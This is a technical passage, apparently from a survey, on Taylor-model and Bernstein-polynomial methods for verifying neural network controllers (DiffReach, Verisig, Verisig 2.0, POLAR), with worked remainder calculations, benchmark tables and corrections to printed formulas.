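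A linear function of six inputs has seven coefficients, so the weighted sum takes 448 products instead of the 5,376 needed for a cubic. Applying the activation takes only a few more. Linear bound propagation needs two such functions, which doubles the count. In general, a cubic in n inputs has (n + 2)(n + 3)/6 times as many coefficients as a linear function, which is 12 times as many for six inputs and 35 times as many for twelve.

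In tests by Wang and colleagues, their tool took 10.1 seconds on a single thread for the six-input attitude controller and 809.4 seconds for a controller with twelve inputs and the same hidden layers. The larger number of terms can explain only part of this 80-fold increase. At order 3, going from six to twelve variables multiplies the number of terms by 5.4 and the work in each multiplication by 6.4. The two controllers also belong to different physical systems, and Wang and colleagues say that scalability also depends on the length and number of control steps. The neurons in a layer can be processed independently, so using twelve threads cut the time for the twelve-input controller to 316.8 seconds.

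### Truncation and cutoff on two variables

Besides truncating, programs can apply a cutoff, which removes terms with small coefficients whatever their degree. A chain of two tanh neurons shows how truncation and the cutoff affect the remainder. The inputs x and y lie in [−1, 1], so the first neuron's pre-activation, h = 0.4x + 0.1y, lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. The second neuron takes the first one's output with weight 1. The Taylor models have order 3.

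For the first neuron, tanh(h) lies in h − h³/3 ± 0.0042. Multiplied out, the polynomial is

0.4x + 0.1y − 0.0213x³ − 0.016x²y − 0.004xy² − 0.0003y³.

It has degree 3, so nothing has to be truncated yet. The second neuron inserts h − h³/3 into z − z³/3, which gives

h − 2h³/3 + h⁵/3 − h⁷/9 + h⁹/81.

Expanded in x and y, this polynomial has 30 terms, and 24 of them have degree 5 or higher. Truncation removes those 24. Since h is at most 0.5 in absolute value, they add up to at most 0.0104 + 0.0009 + 0.00002, or 0.0113. The program widens the remainder by that amount and keeps

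0.4x + 0.1y − 0.0427x³ − 0.032x²y − 0.008xy² − 0.0007y³.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.01, far larger than a real program would use. The last two terms fall below it. Neither xy² nor y³ exceeds 1 in absolute value on this box, so removing the two terms widens the remainder by another 0.0087 and leaves four terms.

The remainder also contains two errors that would exist even if no terms were discarded. The first neuron's ±0.0042 passes through without growing, because the slope of z − z³/3 is never above 1 on this range, and the second neuron's cubic approximation adds ±0.0028. The total is ±0.027, about three quarters of which comes from the discarded terms.

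If the next layer subtracts the output of an identical neuron, the polynomials cancel but the remainders add up to ±0.054. If the program had kept all 30 terms, the terms it dropped would also have cancelled, leaving a remainder of ±0.014. Truncation and cutoff therefore keep the polynomial small but make the remainder larger.

In practice the cutoff can be much smaller. On a box scaled to [−1, 1] in every variable, a dropped term adds at most the absolute value of its coefficient to each side of the remainder interval. Even if a cutoff of 10⁻⁶ dropped all 84 terms of a cubic in six variables, the remainder would widen by less than 0.0001 on each side. Choosing a cutoff for an unscaled box needs more care, because a term's size then also depends on the widths of the variables.

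*NN2Poly* also imposes a maximum order at every layer, because the higher-order coefficients tend to be close to zero in practice. According to the paper, order 2 or 3 should be enough for data with quadratic relations. A polynomial used for prediction can omit the higher-order terms, but an enclosure has to account for each one. *Taylor models and floating-point arithmetic* proves that COSY INFINITY's algorithms for adding Taylor models, multiplying them, and multiplying them by a number return valid enclosures in floating-point arithmetic.

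### Image inputs

A greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 inputs. If every pixel can vary independently, a full quadratic has 308,505 terms and a full cubic has 80,931,145. At eight bytes per coefficient, a cubic takes about 650 megabytes for each neuron, or 41 gigabytes for a layer of 64. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and its cubic has 4.8 billion terms. A linear function needs only 785 coefficients for the greyscale image and 3,073 for the colour image.

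Cutoff doesn't solve this problem, because the program has to compute or bound the small terms before dropping them, and there are so many that their sum may be large. If the 81 million quadratic and cubic terms of the greyscale image all had coefficients just below 10⁻⁶, moving them to the remainder would widen it by up to 81. Fitting one polynomial to the whole network, as *ReachNN* does, avoids composing the layers, but the number of terms still grows with the number of inputs. A dense model above order 1 is therefore impractical for images in which every pixel varies.

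For a given degree, the number of terms depends on the number of independent variables, which can be smaller than the number of inputs. If only six pixels are uncertain, a cubic has 84 terms again. If an image changes only with a rotation angle and a brightness setting, a cubic has 10, provided each pixel's value can first be enclosed as a function of those two variables. The reduction is smaller in a spacecraft docking task used by Wang and colleagues, where the controller network has six inputs that a preprocessing step computes from five state variables.

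### Fixed-shape Taylor models on GPUs

Truncation limits the number of terms, but in a conventional implementation that number still varies. This suits an ordinary processor, which can work through a list of whatever terms are present. Graphics processors (GPUs), however, are fastest when they apply the same operation to large, fixed-size arrays.

Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, therefore fix the shape of the polynomial in advance. Their tool, DiffReach, computes reachable sets, meaning all states a system can be in at a given time. It is written in JAX, a Python library for numerical computing. For a system with n state variables, let z contain the state variables and the time τ within the current step. Each Taylor model then has one of two forms,

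c + Az + I or c + Az + Bτz + I,

where c is a vector, A and B are matrices with n rows and n + 1 columns, and I contains the remainders. The second form, which Shen and Chou call quasi-quadratic, includes τ² and the product of τ with each state variable. It has no products of two state variables.

For one quadrotor with 12 state variables, the second form has 324 polynomial coefficients, whereas full cubics in the same variables and time would have 6,720. For six quadrotors with 72 state variables, the counts are 10,584 and about 5.1 million. Storage for n state variables grows as n², compared with n³ for a full quadratic. Composing and bounding the models reduces to matrix operations, which the GPU can run for many initial sets at once. The program can also differentiate the result, so training can adjust a network to shrink its reachable sets.

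These polynomials describe how the physical system moves. For neural networks, Shen and Chou consider linear Taylor models too loose, because each layer is approximated without regard to the later layers. They think higher-order models require too much computation. They use CROWN, a form of linear bound propagation, and require its lower and upper functions to have the same slopes, so that the two form a linear Taylor model.

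CROWN normally expects a box as its input, and a reachable set in Taylor model form is not a box. DiffReach treats the remainder of that set as additional inputs, r, and applies CROWN to the network with c + Az + r as its input, where z and r both range over boxes. The slopes for z go into the new polynomial, and interval arithmetic turns the contribution of r into part of the new remainder, so the network's output remains a function of the same variables as the state. If the incoming model has a quasi-quadratic term, DiffReach first replaces it with an interval. Shen and Chou expect the loss to be modest because the time steps are short.

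POLAR carries Taylor models through the network layer by layer. It has been wrongly grouped with tools that typically convert Taylor models to intervals before bounding the network.

The networks in the experiments are small. The largest has three hidden layers of 96 neurons, and the neural controllers have two layers of 64. Shen and Chou ran a randomly initialized network of the largest size for ten time steps from 128 initial sets on an RTX 4090 GPU. DiffReach was about 100 times faster than applying CROWN to all the time steps jointly, but its sets were slightly larger. On a quadrotor model given by equations, the interval-based tool immrax was slightly faster than DiffReach, but its sets were much looser and were infinite in up to 95% of cases.

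Running time increased much more slowly than the number of state variables. A hundred steps took 0.14 seconds for one quadrotor and 0.20 seconds for a swarm of six. For the swarm, the position bounds were on average 1.37 times as wide as the spread of 100,000 simulated trajectories. Simulation can miss extreme states, so the true overestimate may be smaller. A robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables gave looser results. The bounds on the position of its tip were 1.75 and 1.96 times as wide as the simulated spread in the two directions. Splitting the initial set into 512 parts reduced these ratios to 1.53 and 1.44 and increased the time from 0.05 to 0.39 seconds.

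The fixed shape cannot represent curvature in the state variables. In the chain of two tanh neurons, a linear model expanded at the midpoint keeps only 0.4x + 0.1y, and the cubic terms contribute up to 0.083 to the remainder. Fitting the slope to the whole interval, which replaces h with 0.875h, reduces that contribution to 0.021. Well-chosen slopes thus remove much of the added error on a single box, but the overestimation still shrinks more slowly than a cubic model's as the box narrows. Shen and Chou do not compare DiffReach with a higher-order Taylor model tool, so their results don't show how much of its overestimation comes from the fixed shape.

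The overestimation grows over long runs. For a quadrotor with a neural controller in continuous time, the median volume of the reachable sets was 1.9 times the simulated volume at the original horizon and 18.6 times at five times that horizon. These medians exclude runs whose sets became infinite. Splitting the initial set into eight parts along the roll, pitch and yaw angles reduced the ratio at the longest horizon to 6.2 and the share of runs with infinite sets from 42% to 24%.

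## Verisig and Verisig 2.0: controlling the remainder layer by layer

A neural network controller runs at every control step, so the remainder from one pass through the network enters the next pass along with the system's state. Over dozens of steps, a small remainder can grow until the bounds are useless. A group at the University of Pennsylvania ran into this problem over three versions of its tool Verisig. The original version did not expand the activation function.

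### The sigmoid as a differential equation

*Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2019) verifies closed loops, in which a physical system and its controller each act on the other's output. The leading tools for neural networks at the time verified ReLU networks by solving large sets of linear constraints, so they could not handle the differential equations of a car or a quadrotor. Tools for hybrid systems could enclose the solutions of differential equations but did not accept neural networks as input. A hybrid system switches between modes, each with its own differential equations, and may reset its variables at a switch. *Verisig* rewrites the network as a hybrid system so that one tool can process the whole loop.

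The sigmoid makes this possible because its derivative is a simple function of its value, σ′ = σ(1 − σ). For a fixed pre-activation z, let g(t) = σ(tz). Then

g′(t) = z · g(t) · (1 − g(t)), with g(0) = 1/2,

and g(1) is σ(z). Solving this equation from t = 0 to t = 1 therefore computes the activation. For tanh, the equation is g′ = z(1 − g²) with g(0) = 0.

A network with L layers of N neurons becomes a hybrid system with L + 1 modes and 2N states, N for the values g and N for the pre-activations. When t reaches 1, the system switches to the mode of the next layer, where the weights and biases determine the new pre-activations and every g resets to 1/2. Time in the physical system does not advance during this process.

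The conversion is exact, so all approximation happens in the solver. Ivanov and colleagues used Flow*, which encloses the solutions of differential equations in Taylor models. It finds the polynomial by Picard iteration, which substitutes an approximate solution into the right-hand side of the equation and integrates to get a better one. Starting from g = 1/2, one round gives 1/2 + tz/4, and the next gives 1/2 + tz/4 − (tz)³/48. At t = 1, these are the first terms of the sigmoid's Taylor series at 0.

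Ivanov and colleagues also consider whether an algorithm could, in principle, decide every such verification problem. Such an algorithm exists for ReLU networks with linear constraints. For sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, they prove that one exists under mild assumptions on the weights and the input intervals. For sigmoid networks with more layers, one exists if Schanuel's conjecture, an open problem about exponentials, is true.

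One of Verisig's two case studies was Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to back up one hill to gain enough momentum to climb the other. The controller earns 100 points for reaching the top and loses 0.1u² points at each step for a thrust of u. The task normally counts as solved if the average reward over 100 random runs is at least 90. For a sigmoid network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons, Verisig proved that the reward is at least 90 from every starting position between −0.59 and −0.4. The proof took 12 runs of 8 to 24 minutes, each covering part of that interval. It failed for starting positions from −0.6 to −0.59 because a car that starts at −0.6 earns only 88.

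The other case study was a quadrotor whose tanh controller chooses among eight actions. Verisig proved that the quadrotor stays within 0.32 metres of its planned path. The proof took 16 verification runs of 11 to 59 minutes each. Much of that time went to cases where the controller could choose different actions for different states in the enclosure, because Verisig had to follow each possible action separately.

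The running time for the network alone grew linearly with the number of layers. Ivanov and colleagues compared it with the running time of a mixed-integer program, which replaces each sigmoid with about 100 straight pieces and uses an optimizer to select among them. The optimizer was faster on small or shallow networks, but its running time grew exponentially with depth.

### A Taylor series instead of an integration

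Verisig solved a differential equation for every neuron at every control step to obtain a polynomial that one can write down directly. *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Carpenter et al., 2020) therefore dropped the integration. The new version follows the basic layer-by-layer procedure, with a Taylor series and a Lagrange error bound for each activation. The coefficients in the sigmoid's derivatives are related to the Eulerian numbers, a known family of integers, so the program can look them up in a table. Flow* still handles the physical system, and Taylor models pass between it and the network analysis without conversion to intervals.

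The paper includes a small example. Two states, x₁ in [0, 0.1] and x₂ in [−0.1, 0.5], determine a measurement

y ∈ 2x₁² + 3x₂² − 0.4x₁x₂ + x₁ ± 0.01,

which interval arithmetic bounds by [−0.03, 0.884]. A single neuron computes σ(0.2y + 0.1), so its pre-activation lies in [0.094, 0.277], with midpoint 0.185 and half-width 0.091. On so narrow an interval, the quadratic Taylor polynomial of the sigmoid is off by at most 0.000016. (The paper prints an error interval that contains only negative numbers. This can't be right, because the error is zero at the midpoint.)

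The measurement's own remainder contributes much more error here. The weight of 0.2 scales it from ±0.01 to ±0.002, and the sigmoid's slope of about 0.248 scales that to ±0.0005. This is about 30 times the new error, and a higher-order Taylor polynomial would not reduce it.

The Taylor series made Verisig roughly ten times faster. Most Mountain Car runs took about half a minute instead of more than ten minutes, and runs for a cruise controller that follows another car took about 25 minutes instead of more than nine hours. The gain was smaller for the quadrotor because its physical system accounts for more of the computation. The hardest test was a model racing car that steers around a corner using 21 laser distance readings. Its runs took less than an hour, while some had taken more than a day with the old version. The remainders were also smaller.

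Ivanov and colleagues still had to divide the starting sets by hand, into as many as 40 pieces for the racing car. If the set of possible positions is too large, a laser ray may hit different walls, and each case needs its own analysis.

The comparison with the mixed-integer program also changed. On the cruise controller, most of the optimizer's runs took more than an hour, and Ivanov and colleagues stopped some after 24 hours. The runs that finished had about ten times the error of the Taylor models. The controller's inputs include the distance and the speed difference between the two cars, which both depend on the same underlying states. The mixed-integer program loses that connection because it takes a separate interval for each input.

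### How the remainder grows

A second-order expansion shows how a neuron changes the remainder it receives. Suppose the pre-activation lies in p + I, where p is a polynomial, and let m be the expansion point. Write e for the unknown error, which lies in I, and E for the error interval of the activation's expansion. The neuron's output then lies in

σ(m) + σ′(m)(p − m + e) + ½σ″(m)(p − m + e)² + E.

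Multiplying out separates the terms without e from those with it. The terms without e form the new polynomial,

σ(m) + σ′(m)(p − m) + ½σ″(m)(p − m)²,

and everything else goes into the new remainder,

σ′(m)·I + σ″(m)·Int(p − m)·I + ½σ″(m)·I² + E.

If the new polynomial exceeds the order, truncation adds one more interval.

*Verisig 2.0* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2021) carries out the same calculation in powers of p, but the printed result omits a factor of ½. The coefficient of p² is printed as σ″(m) and should be ½σ″(m). The remainder is missing the same factor, so its terms σ″(m)·Int(p)·I and σ″(m)·I² are twice as large as they should be. The ½ does appear in the initial expansion and in the constant term. At p = m the polynomial should equal σ(m), but for the sigmoid at m = 1 the printed version gives 0.686 instead of 0.731.

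Even with the factor restored, writing the remainder in powers of p makes it wider. The terms linear in I become (σ′(m) − mσ″(m))·I and σ″(m)·Int(p)·I, and interval arithmetic can no longer cancel the two contributions of m. For the sigmoid at m = 1 with a polynomial range of [0.5, 1.5], this form multiplies the old remainder by 0.424, compared with 0.242 for the centred form, which uses Int(p − m). The sigmoid's steepest slope on that range is 0.235, so the centred form is nearly as good as possible.

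The formula extends to a whole network. Let δₖ be the vector of remainder half-widths after layer k. The affine map of layer k turns the previous half-widths into sₖ = |Wₖ|δₖ₋₁, where |Wₖ| contains the absolute values of the weights. For each neuron of the layer,

δₖ = (|σ′(m)| + |σ″(m)|·r)·sₖ + ½|σ″(m)|·sₖ² + εₖ,

where r is the half-width of Int(p − m), and εₖ contains the activation's error and the truncated terms. While the remainders are small, the term with sₖ² hardly matters. Every new error εₖ then gets multiplied by the weights and slopes of all later layers.

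The slope of the sigmoid is at most 1/4, so a neuron tends to shrink the remainder if the absolute values of its incoming weights add up to less than about 4. For tanh, the threshold is about 1. If each neuron in a layer has 20 incoming weights with an average absolute value of 0.3, the absolute values add up to 6. When the pre-activations are near zero, such a layer multiplies the remainder by about 1.5 with sigmoids and about 6 with tanh. Over three layers, the factors are about 3.4 and 216. The actual errors usually grow less, because errors can cancel when weights have opposite signs.

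In *Verisig 2.0*, Ivanov and colleagues identify Int(p)·I as a major source of this growth. The term replaces the polynomial, which depends on the inputs, with an interval. This causes wrapping whenever a layer's pre-activations jointly fill a thin, tilted set.

The term's size depends on the pre-activation range. In the example with the measurement y, it adds less than 1% to the inherited remainder. For tanh near 0.66, where its curvature is greatest, the term adds 0.385 to a slope of 0.667 when the range has half-width 0.5. The absolute values in |Wₖ| also cause wrapping, even on narrow ranges.

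### Preconditioning on two neurons

Makino and Berz had already developed a countermeasure for differential equations. Preconditioning writes a Taylor model as a composition of two, so that the outer one is aligned with the coordinate axes and wraps less. Verisig 2.0 applies it to each layer of the network. The following two pre-activations show the steps, with x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1]:

z₁ = 0.3x₁ + 0.1x₂ ± 0.01,

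z₂ = 1 + 0.4x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.05x₁² ± 0.01.

The program splits the model into its constants (0, 1), its linear part, its higher-order part (0, 0.05x₁²) and its remainder. The coefficients of the linear part form a matrix M with rows (0.3, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.3). A QR factorization writes M as the product of an orthonormal matrix Q, here a rotation with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and an upper triangular matrix R with rows (0.5, 0.3) and (0, 0.1).

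Next, the program introduces rotated coordinates u₁ and u₂. It multiplies the higher-order part and the remainder by the transpose of Q, which undoes the rotation:

u₁ = 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.04x₁² ± 0.014,

u₂ = 0.1x₂ + 0.03x₁² ± 0.014.

This is the inner model. The outer model contains only the constants and Q:

z₁ = 0.6u₁ − 0.8u₂,

z₂ = 1 + 0.8u₁ + 0.6u₂.

Rotating the axes allows a smaller enclosing box. The linear parts of z₁ and z₂ fill a parallelogram of area 0.2. The smallest box around it with sides parallel to the z-axes has area 1.12, while a box aligned with the u-axes has area 0.32.

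The activation then acts on the outer model, which has no remainder. The sigmoid has slope 1/4 and no curvature at 0, so the output of the first neuron is 0.5 + 0.15u₁ − 0.2u₂ plus the error of the expansion. For the second neuron, which has its expansion point at 1, the result is 0.731 + 0.197(0.8u₁ + 0.6u₂) − 0.045(0.8u₁ + 0.6u₂)² plus an error. Finally, the program substitutes the inner model for u₁ and u₂, which gives a single Taylor model in x₁ and x₂, and moves on to the next layer. (The printed algorithm inserts the original remainder, ±0.01, in this last step. Only the rotated one, ±0.014, gives a valid enclosure.)

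In this example, preconditioning makes the remainder larger. Substituting the inner model into the output of the first neuron gives an inherited remainder of (0.15 + 0.2) · 0.014, or ±0.0049, compared with 0.25 · 0.01, or ±0.0025, without preconditioning. The remainder grows because rotating it puts a new box around it, and rotating it back does so again.

The range of the pre-activation doesn't improve either. Adding the absolute values of the coefficients already gives the exact range of a linear function over a box, so no rotation can tighten it. Here the program gets a bound of ±0.41 on z₁ directly, but only ±0.60 from the ranges of u₁ and u₂.

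Preconditioning works for differential equations because the solver keeps the two models separate between steps. The remainder stays in rotated coordinates, and the solver multiplies the matrices together before applying them to an interval. For example, Neumaier's matrix inflates an ordinary remainder box about ten-billion-fold in ten steps. With a QR factorization at every step, the factor is about 7,200, which is also the largest deviation that can occur. If the solver merged the two models after each step, the remainder would become an ordinary box again and grow at least tenfold every time.

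A worked example by Neher and colleagues also shows that merging can widen the remainder. In the first step of a nonlinear problem, rotating one remainder and rotating it back widens it from [−0.000051, 0.000079] to [−0.000112, 0.000140]. They merge the models only as a check and leave the step out of the method itself. Even without merging, the preconditioned remainders are larger than the ordinary ones after two steps, and the advantage of preconditioning appears only after several more.

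In *Verisig 2.0*, Ivanov and colleagues considered keeping a separate model for each layer. They decided against it because most of the variability would end up in the innermost model, so later layers would benefit less. Unlike a differential equation, a network applies its activation to each coordinate separately, which ties every layer to the original axes. Their experiments don't show how much preconditioning helps, because they never turned off preconditioning alone. By the arithmetic above, the algorithm as printed should widen the remainder when the linear terms dominate. POLAR, a later method, instead keeps each remainder together with the matrices that act on it.

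### Shrink wrapping and a flaw in its theorem

Preconditioning at best slows the growth of the remainder. Shrink wrapping, also by Makino and Berz, replaces the Taylor model with a slightly larger one whose polynomial accounts for the error, leaving no remainder interval.

*Shrink wrapping for Taylor models revisited* (Bünger, 2017) uses a one-dimensional example to show why a larger set can lead to tighter bounds later. Suppose a quantity lies in x ± 0.1 for x in [−1, 1], and the next step squares it. Multiplying the Taylor model by itself gives x² ± 0.21, whose range is [−0.21, 1.21]. The model 1.1x has the same range as x ± 0.1 but no remainder. Its square is 1.21x², with a range of [0, 1.21]. This bound is tighter because squaring the polynomial uses the fact that both factors are the same number, while interval multiplication treats their remainders as independent.

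The replacement preserves the set of possible values but loses the connection between each value and its x. The variables then describe points in the new set, not the original starting state.

In several dimensions, the program has to work out how much larger the new set must be. Makino and Berz first transform the model so that its polynomial part is x + S(x), where S is small, with errors of up to d in each of the v coordinates. Let s be a bound on the values of S and t a bound on its partial derivatives. Their theorem states that multiplying the polynomial by

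q = 1 + d / ((1 − (v − 1)t)(1 − s))

produces a set that contains the old one together with its errors.

Bünger found that the theorem is false. One of his counterexamples has two variables, d = 0.005, and the polynomial part

(x₁, x₂ + 0.1(x₁² − x₂²)).

Here s is 0.1 and t is 0.2, so q is about 1.0069. The polynomial maps the corner (1, 1) to itself. With an error of −0.005 in the first coordinate and +0.005 in the second, the new set has to contain (0.995, 1.005). But when the first coordinate is 0.995, the second coordinate in the enlarged set is at most about 1.0046.

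The proof assumed that multiplying a set by a number greater than 1 moves its boundary outwards by a certain amount in every coordinate direction. That holds for a box centred at the origin, but the upper edge of the set in the counterexample slopes upwards towards the corner, and multiplication also moves it sideways. The edge point above 0.995 was above 0.988 before the multiplication, where the edge is lower. The shortfall here is tiny, but any shortfall means the bounds are not guaranteed. Making s, t and d small does not help, because Bünger has counterexamples with them as small as one likes.

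His correction stretches the domain instead of the result, replacing p(x) with p(qx). In the simplest version, t has to bound the partial derivatives of S on the stretched box, and the factor for n variables is

q = 1 + d / (1 − nt),

provided nt is below 1. The counterexample then needs a factor of about 1.0084, and at 0.995 the new set reaches up to 1.0057, which is enough.

Let x be a point in the original box and v an error. We need a point y in the stretched box with y + S(y) = x + S(x) + v, or equivalently y = x + S(x) − S(y) + v. If y is within q − 1 of x in every coordinate, then S(x) − S(y) is at most nt(q − 1), so the right-hand side is within nt(q − 1) + d of x, which equals q − 1 by the choice of q. The right-hand side, as a function of y, therefore maps the box of points within q − 1 of x into itself, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a solution.

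For practical use, Bünger gives a sharper version with a separate factor for each coordinate. His program estimates the factors in at most three rounds, stops if one exceeds 1.01, and then verifies the result. Bünger tested it on an asteroid's orbit over 5.5 years. The program's bounds were tighter than those of three older solvers, so the correction did not make them impractically loose. However, a solver that combined shrink wrapping with QR preconditioning could follow the orbit for 23 years, while Bünger's, which had no preconditioning, stopped after about 7.6 years.

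Even with the correction, shrink wrapping has another weakness. It must invert the matrix of linear coefficients, which becomes nearly singular when a system contracts faster in some directions than in others. Neher and colleagues tested a linear system in which one direction keeps its length and two shrink at different rates. After 100 time units, QR preconditioning enclosed the first coordinate in [0.1456, 0.1473], while shrink wrapping, in its original form, gave a bound of about ±10¹¹¹. Both methods worked on a pure rotation, which changes no lengths. A stabilizing controller is designed to contract the system's state, so uneven contraction is likely to occur in practice.

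### Resetting to a box

Ivanov and colleagues describe standard shrink wrapping, but their tool, Verisig 2.0, uses the name for a simpler operation. It computes an interval for each state variable and continues with the resulting box, representing each variable by a constant and one linear term of its own, with no remainder. It does this to the physical system's state when a remainder exceeds 10⁻⁶ and makes up more than 1% of the total range.

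Bünger's counterexamples do not affect this operation, because a box of intervals that contains the Taylor model is a valid enclosure whatever the shape of the polynomial, and the operation does not require inverting a matrix.

The reset discards the dependency between the state variables. Suppose the linear parts of two states are 0.3x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.4x₁ + 0.3x₂, as in the preconditioning example. Their difference is 0.1x₁ + 0.2x₂, which lies within ±0.3. After the reset, the two states vary independently within ±0.4 and ±0.7, so their difference can be anything within ±1.1. For a cruise controller, this difference might be the distance between two cars. The reset also discards any curvature in the set.

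Because the threshold is 1%, the polynomial may still describe nearly all of the set accurately when the reset happens. In this example, the box has 5.6 times the area of the parallelogram, whereas enlarging the parallelogram to absorb a small remainder would add only a few percent to its area. The box fits much better when each state depends mainly on its own variable. Ivanov and colleagues say that initial experiments showed no loss of precision compared with the standard method, though they give no figures. They warn that resetting too often can add error by removing useful information, so the tool waits until the remainder reaches a certain size.

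### The 2021 evaluation

For *Verisig 2.0*, Ivanov and colleagues tested 17 controllers on ten benchmark systems. The networks ranged from two hidden layers of 16 neurons to three layers of 100 and two layers of 200. Most tasks were to prove that the system reaches a goal region from every state in a small starting set. The paper compares the new tool with the Taylor series version of Verisig, with ReachNN*, which fits a polynomial to the whole network, and with NNV, a tool designed mainly for ReLU networks.

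The table gives running times in seconds for some of the controllers. "Unknown" means the bounds were too loose to prove the property, and a dash means the tool could not handle the type of system.

| System | Network | Verisig 2.0, 40 cores | Verisig 2.0, one core | Verisig | ReachNN* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | sigmoid, 2 × 20 | 40 | 49 | unknown | 69 |
| B2 | tanh, 2 × 20 | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
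| B5 | sigmoid, 3 × 100 | 51 | 196 | 1,063 | 31 |
| B5 | tanh, 3 × 100 | 48 | 168 | unknown | unknown |
| Tora | sigmoid, 3 × 20 | 50 | 83 | 136 | 13,402 |
| Cruise control | tanh, 3 × 20 | 529 | 1,512 | unknown | crashed |
| Mountain Car | sigmoid, 2 × 16 | 48 | 52 | 33 | – |
| Mountain Car | sigmoid, 2 × 200 | 1,241 | 4,311 | unknown | – |
| Racing car | tanh, 2 × 64 | 3,411 | 3,654 | 52,021 | – |

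Verisig 2.0 proved the property for 16 of the 17 controllers, while Verisig proved it for 11. ReachNN* proved it for 9 of the 13 controllers it could handle, and NNV proved it for none of those 13. Since Verisig also carries Taylor models through the network, the five additional proofs are the best evidence that the new version keeps its bounds tighter. They don't show which change was responsible, because preconditioning, the reset and a new implementation were all introduced together.

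The paper reports that Verisig 2.0, running on 40 cores, is up to 21 times faster than Verisig and 268 times faster than ReachNN*. Verisig can use only one core, and when both tools run on one core, the 21-fold advantage on B5 falls to about 5. On the racing car, Verisig 2.0 is still 14 times faster than Verisig on a single core. ReachNN* ran with a graphics processor, so Ivanov and colleagues consider the comparison with the 40-core version fair. The factor of 268 comes from Tora, which has four state variables. Methods that sample the network's outputs need many more samples as the number of variables grows. On B5, which has three variables, ReachNN* was faster than Verisig 2.0.

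More cores help most with wide networks. For the Mountain Car network with 200 neurons per layer, 40 cores cut the time by a factor of 3.5. For the one with 16 neurons, they saved four seconds, because most of the computation there is for the physical system.

No tool could prove the property for the tanh controller of B2, although three verified the sigmoid controller of the same system in 32 seconds or less. Ivanov and colleagues don't explain the difference. The starting set of B2 is 0.2 wide in both coordinates, twice as wide as those of B1 and B3. The maximum slope of tanh is also four times that of the sigmoid, which lets remainders grow faster if the weights are similar. Either could contribute, but the controllers have different weights, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the activation.

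On Mountain Car, Ivanov and colleagues also found that the remainder of the car's position grew significantly faster with a larger network. This may be because, in the recursion over layers, the growth in each layer depends on the sum of the absolute weights into a neuron. If typical weights shrink in proportion to 1/√N as the number of neurons N increases, a common choice when training starts, that sum grows like √N. Going from 16 to 200 neurons would then increase it by a factor of about 3.5. Ivanov and colleagues caution against reading too much into the remainder alone, because it also depends on the size and shape of the true reachable set. They left a rigorous analysis of network size to future work, along with the question of which depths and weights make a network easier to verify.

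## POLAR and POLAR-Express: choosing the polynomial and delaying the interval step

Verisig 2.0 expands every activation in a Taylor polynomial and converts the inherited remainders into intervals at each layer. POLAR and its 2023 successor, POLAR-Express, also try a Bernstein polynomial for each neuron, and they delay converting inherited remainders into intervals until the network's output. According to Wang and colleagues, the two tools are identical on networks without ReLUs when POLAR-Express runs on a single thread. For ReLUs, POLAR-Express has a tighter Bernstein enclosure.

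### A Bernstein polynomial for one neuron

Suppose a neuron's pre-activation z lies in [l, u]. The Bernstein polynomial of order k for the activation σ is

B(z) = Σ σ(zᵢ) · C(k, i) · tⁱ(1 − t)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, …, k,

where t = (z − l)/(u − l) and the points zᵢ = l + i(u − l)/k divide [l, u] into k equal parts. Bernstein coefficients appeared earlier as a way to bound a known polynomial. Here the coefficients are values of the activation, and the formula produces a new polynomial that approximates it. This takes k + 1 function values and no derivatives. *ReachNN* applies the same idea to a whole network at once.

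B(z) is a weighted average of the values σ(zᵢ), so it stays within the range of the activation, whereas a Taylor polynomial leaves that range when the interval is wide. The table gives the largest actual error of each cubic polynomial for tanh.

| Pre-activation range | Taylor, order 3 | Bernstein, order 3 |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.25 | 0.00013 | 0.0015 |
| ±0.5 | 0.0038 | 0.011 |
| ±1 | 0.095 | 0.062 |
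| ±2 | 1.63 | 0.21 |

An early version of the POLAR paper, submitted by Huang and colleagues to ICLR 2022, used Bernstein polynomials for every activation, partly on the grounds that they are always more accurate than a Taylor expansion of the same order. The first two rows of the table contradict this. Bernstein polynomials don't reproduce even a parabola. On [0, 1], the Bernstein polynomial of order k for t² is t² + t(1 − t)/k, which is too high by 1/(4k) in the middle. In general, their error shrinks only as the square of the interval's width, whatever the order, so using them alone would lose the main advantage of a high order on narrow ranges. POLAR-Express therefore computes both the Bernstein and the Taylor polynomial.

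### Why the sampled error bound is valid

A Bernstein polynomial needs its own error bound, since Lagrange's formula applies only to Taylor polynomials. POLAR divides [l, u] into m equal cells and compares B with σ at the midpoint c of each cell. The bound is

ε = (largest |B(c) − σ(c)| over all midpoints) + L · (u − l)/m,

where L is a Lipschitz constant of σ on [l, u], meaning that σ never changes by more than L times the change in z. For the sigmoid L = 1/4 always works, and for tanh L = 1.

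Sampling alone proves nothing about the points in between, so the second term has to cover them. Every z in [l, u] lies within half a cell, (u − l)/(2m), of some midpoint c. By the triangle inequality,

|B(z) − σ(z)| ≤ |B(z) − B(c)| + |B(c) − σ(c)| + |σ(c) − σ(z)|.

The middle term is one of the sampled errors. The last term is at most L(u − l)/(2m), by the definition of L. If B has the same Lipschitz constant as σ, the first term has the same bound, so the first and last terms add up to at most L(u − l)/m.

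*Lipschitz constants for the Bernstein polynomials of a Lipschitz continuous function* (1987) proves that if σ has Lipschitz constant L, so does B. This holds because B′(z) is a weighted average of the slopes of the k straight lines that join neighbouring points (zᵢ, σ(zᵢ)), and none of those slopes exceeds L in absolute value. A Taylor polynomial, however, can be steeper than the function it approximates. The cubic for tanh, z − z³/3, has slope −3 at z = 2, although tanh is never steeper than 1.

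The second term shrinks only in proportion to 1/m, so a tight bound requires many samples. For the sigmoid on [−0.3, 0.3], the cubic Bernstein polynomial has an actual error of 0.000166, while the bound with 2,000 cells is 0.000241. Each sample needs only one evaluation of a polynomial in one variable, however many inputs the network has.

### When the more accurate polynomial gives the larger remainder

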